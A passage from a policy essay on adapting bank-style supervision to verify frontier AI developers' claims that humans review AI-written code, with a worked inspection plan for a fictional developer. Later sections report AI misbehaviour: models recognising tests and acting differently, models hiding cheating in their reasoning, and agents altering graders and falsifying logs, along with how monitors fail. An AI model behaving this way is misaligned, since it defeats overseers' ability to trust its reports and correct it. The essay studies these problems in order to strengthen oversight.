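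Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't ask the OCC's examiners to leave, and it is a crime to lie to them. But evaluators without that authority may still be useful. An evaluator who may publish can embarrass a company, and Anthropic would damage its reputation if it expelled METR after a critical report. The arrangement is probably good at catching honest mistakes, such as a monitor that nobody noticed was off. It is much weaker against a company that decides to hide something, because the company controls the evaluators' access.

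Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, would give evaluators a narrower job. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. This would suit claims of human oversight well. "Humans supervise our research agents" is too vague to disprove, so a developer would have to replace it with something like "a person reads every transcript in the top priority group within two days".

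### Liability for false statements

A company that is hard to inspect may still be careful about what it says if it can be penalized for false statements. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they are following their published frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for these companies, and a public finding of dishonesty would hurt them more.

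The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This could protect a company that says its safeguards are working and later discovers that one was off. Something similar happened at Anthropic, whose August 2026 risk report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded a conclusion it had reached in February. Without the exemption, developers would have good reason not to look for such gaps or publish them. But the exemption may also let a developer that never checks say that it believed its own statement, and a court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

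Consumer protection law covers claims even when they are unrelated to catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices, and it can demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to act. It sent OpenAI a long demand of this kind in 2023. A business that buys an AI service because "a human reviews every flagged action" would have a good complaint if no human did. The law is harder to apply to a claim about who supervises Anthropic's internal research, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

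Investors care more about how a company runs its research, and securities law protects them. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, with engineers increasingly directing and reviewing the work. If the company sells shares to the public, buyers can generally sue over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a personal reason to ask for evidence that engineers review the code.

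US authorities have already used these laws against claims about how much of a company's work was done by people and how much by AI, though in that case the founder allegedly overstated the AI's role rather than the people's. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

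A number like Nate's rate of automation can be checked against company records, but a court might find "under human supervision" too vague to mislead anyone. Liability also works slowly, because investors usually sue after the share price has fallen, and plaintiffs' lawyers can then wait years to see internal documents, as the patients suing Cigna have found. A developer's lawyers, worried about a lawsuit, may also delete useful details from its next report, such as the fact that 50 transcripts a week reach a person.

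## Applying the supervisors' tests to a frontier AI developer

Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes. An inspector could test this claim with the methods supervisors use at banks, device makers and insurers. She could start with a capacity test before her first visit, because Anthropic has published enough information to run one.

### Thirty hours of reading a day

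Anthropic reported in its October 2026 stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the filing.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 had 200 lines of new code to check each day and could read 300 lines an hour. The job would take 40 minutes. At 45 times the volume, the engineer would have 9,000 lines to check a day, which would take 30 hours. Sharing the work wouldn't help, because every colleague would also have 9,000 lines to check.

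The answer depends on the starting figure, so the inspector should try several:

| Lines to check per engineer per day in 2024 | Reading time in 2024 | At 8 times the volume | At 45 times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| 100 | 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 15 hours |
| 200 | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 30 hours |

The eightfold figure comes from earlier in 2026, when PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) compared engineers' daily output with that of 2021 to 2024. A diligent engineer could still just about read everything at that volume. The two multiples may measure different things, so the inspector should ask how each is defined before concluding that output rose more than fivefold in a few months.

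On these assumptions, an engineer who only read code for eight hours would get through 27% of it. This doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers are careless, and lines are a crude unit, since a change that renames a variable in 3,000 places takes a minute to check. But if people review all of the code, they must be doing something other than reading each line, and the inspector has to find out what their review involves.

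### An inspection plan for one claim

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer whose agents write nearly all its code. It tells the public that "our engineers review the code our AI writes", and it has given an inspector access to its records and staff.

**Fix the meaning.** A Larkfield engineer might read every line, skim the AI's summary, check that the automatic tests passed, or approve a batch that another AI has read. People call all of these review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that companies' figures are hard to compare when one counts a quick glance and another a detailed audit. The inspector therefore asks Larkfield to restate its claim so that it could turn out to be false. Larkfield offers this:

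- For code that trains, monitors or restricts models, an engineer who didn't request the change reads every changed line before it takes effect.
- For all other code, an AI reviewer reads each change first, and an engineer reads one line in 20 within a week.

This version sounds less impressive than the original and is much easier to check, but it still needs an owner. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want any answer about control of AI to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested. They would accept an honest "we have not yet stopped anything". Larkfield adds that Ines Kolb, its head of infrastructure, owns the rule, that it took effect on 1 September, and that she has never halted an agent under it.

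The inspector can now repeat the capacity test. If a tenth of each engineer's 9,000 lines falls under the strict rule, reviewing those 900 lines takes three hours. Reviewing one in 20 of the other 8,100 lines adds 405 lines and 81 minutes. The new claim is possible, but the review would take more than half of an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to track how researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. If Larkfield's engineers average 50 minutes a day on review, even the new claim is false.

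She asks for the code history, the approvals, the settings that let anyone skip approval, and the list of changes that people later undid. She also asks for what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, which sets out what AI systems may do with and without a person's approval. She compares this list with the software's settings.

Most developers keep their code in Git, which uses a hash to chain each entry to the one before, as Tarn Mutual could do with its log. But approvals usually sit in separate review software, where an administrator may be able to edit them. Unlike at the insurer, it may also be unclear whether a person pressed the button, because agents often work through an engineer's account. An approval in Kolb's name could have come from her agent. Larkfield can prevent this by requiring her to touch a physical security key for each approval. The inspector shouldn't count an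 approval as human without a safeguard like this.

The inspector interviews reviewers, picking their names from the log, not from a manager's list. She opens a change that the reviewer approved last week and asks what it does, what could have gone wrong and why it was acceptable. She also asks for the last change the reviewer sent back.

A staff survey would be a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and said its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

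The supervisor draws 299 changes at random from the running code, because a change that skipped review may not appear in the review log. If the changes average 400 lines, independent engineers need about 400 hours to reread them all. That is feasible for a regulator, but not for one person on a short visit.

For each output in a sample, Chan and colleagues would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defect surfaced during review, afterwards or in production. Suppose the records for a quarter contain 50 serious defects. Automatic tests caught 20, engineers caught 12 of the remaining 30 in review, and 18 reached the running system. Human review therefore caught 40% of the known defects that got past the tests. The true share is probably lower, because some defects will be undiscovered.

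**Planted errors need agreed safeguards.** A planted flaw in running code could harm everyone who uses it, whereas a wrong recommendation on an insurance claim can harm one customer. Consent matters too. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers without telling them. After the experiment came to light, a leading maintainer barred the university from contributing.

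Larkfield and the inspector therefore agree on rules for the tests. Engineers know that tests will happen during the year, but not when. A filter stops every planted change from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Two people outside the engineering teams hold the list and can cancel the exercise at once. Nobody plants a flaw in a live security control.

The inspector should vary both the code and the summaries that the AI writes for reviewers. If engineers catch 14 of 20 flaws when the summary mentions the affected file, but only 4 of 20 when it doesn't, they are probably relying on the summaries.

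**Report.** She publishes the exact claim, the period, the sample size, the share of changes that nobody reviewed and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, with a margin of error for both shares. She also states what Larkfield made her leave out. Larkfield has good reason to protect its code, but learning that its engineers had skipped 3% of reviews wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

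### Which methods transfer

A register of agents is a close counterpart to a bank's inventory of models. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they treat it as rough because a seller of control tools paid for it. An inspector can check Larkfield's register against its computing bills, since an unregistered agent still uses processors.

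Naming a responsible person works well for large decisions, such as whether agents may change monitoring code without prior approval. For these, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record, started before anyone acts, of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Naming works badly for individual changes, because an engineer whose name is on 9,000 lines of code a day can be blamed for them but probably hasn't read them.

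Effective challenge, the guiding principle of the superseded SR 11-7, also applies to AI developers, and METR has provided an example from outside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had the competence and independence that a bank would want in a validator. Its influence is harder to judge, because it could publish its disagreement but not make Anthropic act on it. At Larkfield, the inspector would look for decisions that changed after someone objected, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of times anyone shut the system down.

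Sampling may work better at a developer than at a bank. AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and intermediate results, which Chan and colleagues think can make their work easier to audit than a person's. For example, an engineer can restore Larkfield's code exactly as it stood on 3 March and run it again, which an examiner can't do with a loan officer's work.

Reversal records are also easy to get, because the code's history includes every change that someone later undid. The inspector can look up who approved those changes and whether the reviewer had raised a doubt. She also needs the changes that reviewers rejected, because an undone change is one that review failed to stop. A low count of either is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

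Pre-sale user testing applies only partly to a frontier AI developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a system in which a regulator sets the requirements for release while the developer trains a model, and the developer then runs experiments to show that it meets them. A test of reviewers would fit into this system. For example, before a new model starts writing Larkfield's monitoring code, 30 engineers could review samples of its work that contain known flaws.

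A device may stay on the market largely unchanged for years, while a developer may replace its model within months. The new model will make different mistakes, so the old test provides little evidence about whether engineers will catch them. A model that staff only use internally also has no date of sale at which a regulator could demand the results. Larkfield would have to repeat the test with every major model, including those it never releases.

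Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment that compares AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If people who review the AI's work do no better than the AI alone, their review adds little. The experiment would provide evidence about review only if the people working with AI check its work rather than split the tasks with it.

### Where the methods break down

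Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Judging each one for ten seconds would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time that month. No inspector should accept a claim that people approve each action at this scale. People can approve the rules that agents follow and examine a sample of the results, and a developer should describe its oversight as doing this.

Speed causes trouble even when there are few items. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't claim that checking must be quicker than building, and they accept that a long review can be a bad one. They worry most about what they call review debt, where a developer trains or releases the next model before anyone has settled serious questions about the last. An inspector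 could measure this at Larkfield by counting the serious findings still open when work on the next model began.

#### AI monitors in place of people

Developers increasingly use AI to read what people can't. An inspector should treat an AI monitor as an automated control, not as human review. Its value depends on which model it watches. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviewed an agent's actions and flagged whether the agent was pursuing a hidden task besides its assigned one. Accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. An unchanged monitor that passed its test in March may therefore fail in September because the agent has improved.

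At Larkfield, the inspector would mix transcripts of known misbehaviour with ordinary ones and count what the monitor misses, repeating the test whenever the agents change. She would also ask whether the same model writes and reviews the code. If it does, it may overlook the same mistake twice, much as a second Uber employee might have copied the first one's answer. Then she would follow some alerts to see whether a person read them and acted on them, because even a monitor that catches 95% of bad actions is of little use if nobody reads its alerts.

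#### Models that recognise tests

Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour in response. An agent that obeys a stop command in a demonstration may therefore fail to obey one in ordinary use.

An AI agent may behave differently in tests than in real work. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI developer can similarly compare an agent's behaviour in tests with logs of its real work, and build tests from real past tasks. This helps less with rare behaviour, because there may be no real example to compare.

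#### Records that the system wrote itself

An engineer with 30 hours of reading will rely on the AI's own account of what it changed and why. Training can make such accounts less honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, and found that it could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google reported doing something similar by accident. During one training run, it exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

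Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but much of the change was in how openly the model disclosed them. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. An inspector should therefore ask how a developer trained its model before deciding how much weight to give the model's explanations.

Activity logs can be unreliable too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in tests at OpenAI that ended in July 2026, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own logs. They argue that the record of an agent's actions should come from the system that watches the agent, just as a trader doesn't settle their own trades. For Larkfield, this means network records, file histories and computing bills that the agents can't edit. The agent's explanation can still help the inspector decide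 where to look, but the inspector shouldn't use it as proof that nothing else happened.

### What resident examiners would change

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR came closer than anyone had before to being a resident examiner at a frontier developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether people review code, but the terms of its access matter for both questions.

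| | OCC at a large national bank | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Continuing, under statute | Eleven weeks, by agreement | Permanent, by contract at first and later by law |
| Funding | Fees that banks must pay | Not from Anthropic, apart from free use of models | A pooled fund that an independent body runs |
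| What the public learns | Formal orders, but rarely lesser findings | Conclusions, with much of the evidence removed | Summaries of decisions and the reason for anything withheld |
| Power to halt an activity | Yes, by formal order | None | Yes, for a short published list of actions |

Confidentiality works in almost opposite ways at the two existing institutions. A bank's customers usually don't learn what an examiner found, but the examiner can act on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers the main conclusions but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what they covered, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

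Inside access can also reveal a difference of emphasis that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have informed readers better. Amodei has conceded the general problem with companies' reports about themselves, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

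A supervisor would need staff who can read training code and notice when a monitor is checking the wrong thing. Bank examiners mostly have other skills, and developers can pay people with these skills more than a public agency can. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) urges governments to build this capacity quickly. Expertise also isn't enough without access. Few outsiders know the subject better than METR's staff, but they had not expected a substantial speed-up before this work, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

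A supervisor can have the power to halt one activity without closing the company. If Larkfield's engineers are skipping reviews of monitoring code, a supervisor could suspend the agents' permission to change that code and let them continue their other work. This narrow power would be easier to use than a power to block a whole model, and so more likely to influence what Larkfield does.

### The case for a bank-style supervisor

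Proposals for such a supervisor predate the incidents of 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that a supervisory authority might need to demand information, investigate sites and require audits, and could keep the worst offenders off the market. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* suggested that some regulators might be stationed permanently in developers' offices.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the most detailed case. They welcome Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators, which Amodei announced in a September 2026 essay arguing that developers should slow down. But they argue that the comparison with bank supervision leaves out what makes it work. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's income after a disagreement. The supervisor can also follow a known sequence of steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and then take action. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish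 has neither that financial protection nor an established way to escalate and act.

The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could stop a developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. This supervision could begin without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks supervised one another before the Federal Reserve existed. Their clearing house inspected members when rumours spread about them, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Banks needed the services that came with membership, whereas a developer that left a voluntary AI scheme would lose some reputation and perhaps nothing else.

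Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond single companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators used stress tests and buffers to guard against weaknesses that many banks shared. If four AI developers relied on similar monitors with the same blind spot, an examiner inside one of them might never notice that the others shared it.

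### The case against

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for this claim. Rereading Larkfield's sample takes about 400 hours, a trivial expense compared with what developers spend on computing. *From Principles to Rules* would also limit close supervision to frontier developers and treat the vast majority of AI systems more lightly.

Delay could be far more harmful. A developer that has to wait for approval while its rivals carry on may lose its position without making anyone safer. Anthropic seems to share this concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but will take the other steps in its plan for slowing down only if the industry does too. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the point, so they ask developers to start by publishing who can stop what.

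A supervisor can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen approved its books. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI supervision would be especially vulnerable because the few people who can do the job often come from the developers and may hope to return. Pooled funding would keep a supervisor from depending on one company's fees, but it wouldn't remove this conflict of interest. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company, and a public supervisor should adopt the same rule.

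Secrecy is a harder problem. If the new supervisor kept its findings confidential, as bank examiners do, the public could learn less than it does from METR's redacted reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a compromise in which developers would hire qualified independent evaluators who publish their reviews, while governments and industry set standards and ensure funding and access. That would keep more of the findings public, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop anything. A supervisor could have that power and still inform the public if the law required it to publish basic numbers, such as the share of changes to monitoring code that nobody read.

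Banks have also failed under close supervision. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Supervisors' findings had also accumulated at Silicon Valley Bank and at HSBC's American bank.

In these cases, supervisors found serious problems but acted too late or too weakly. This is a good reason not to leave the response entirely to examiners' discretion. It is little reason to keep examiners out of AI developers, where finding the problem is still the difficult part. Larkfield could agree in advance that if more than 2% of changes to its monitoring code go unreviewed in any month, its agents lose permission to alter that code until the inspector has drawn a new sample. Someone would still have to decide what counts as reviewed, and Larkfield would have a strong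 incentive to dispute the decision.
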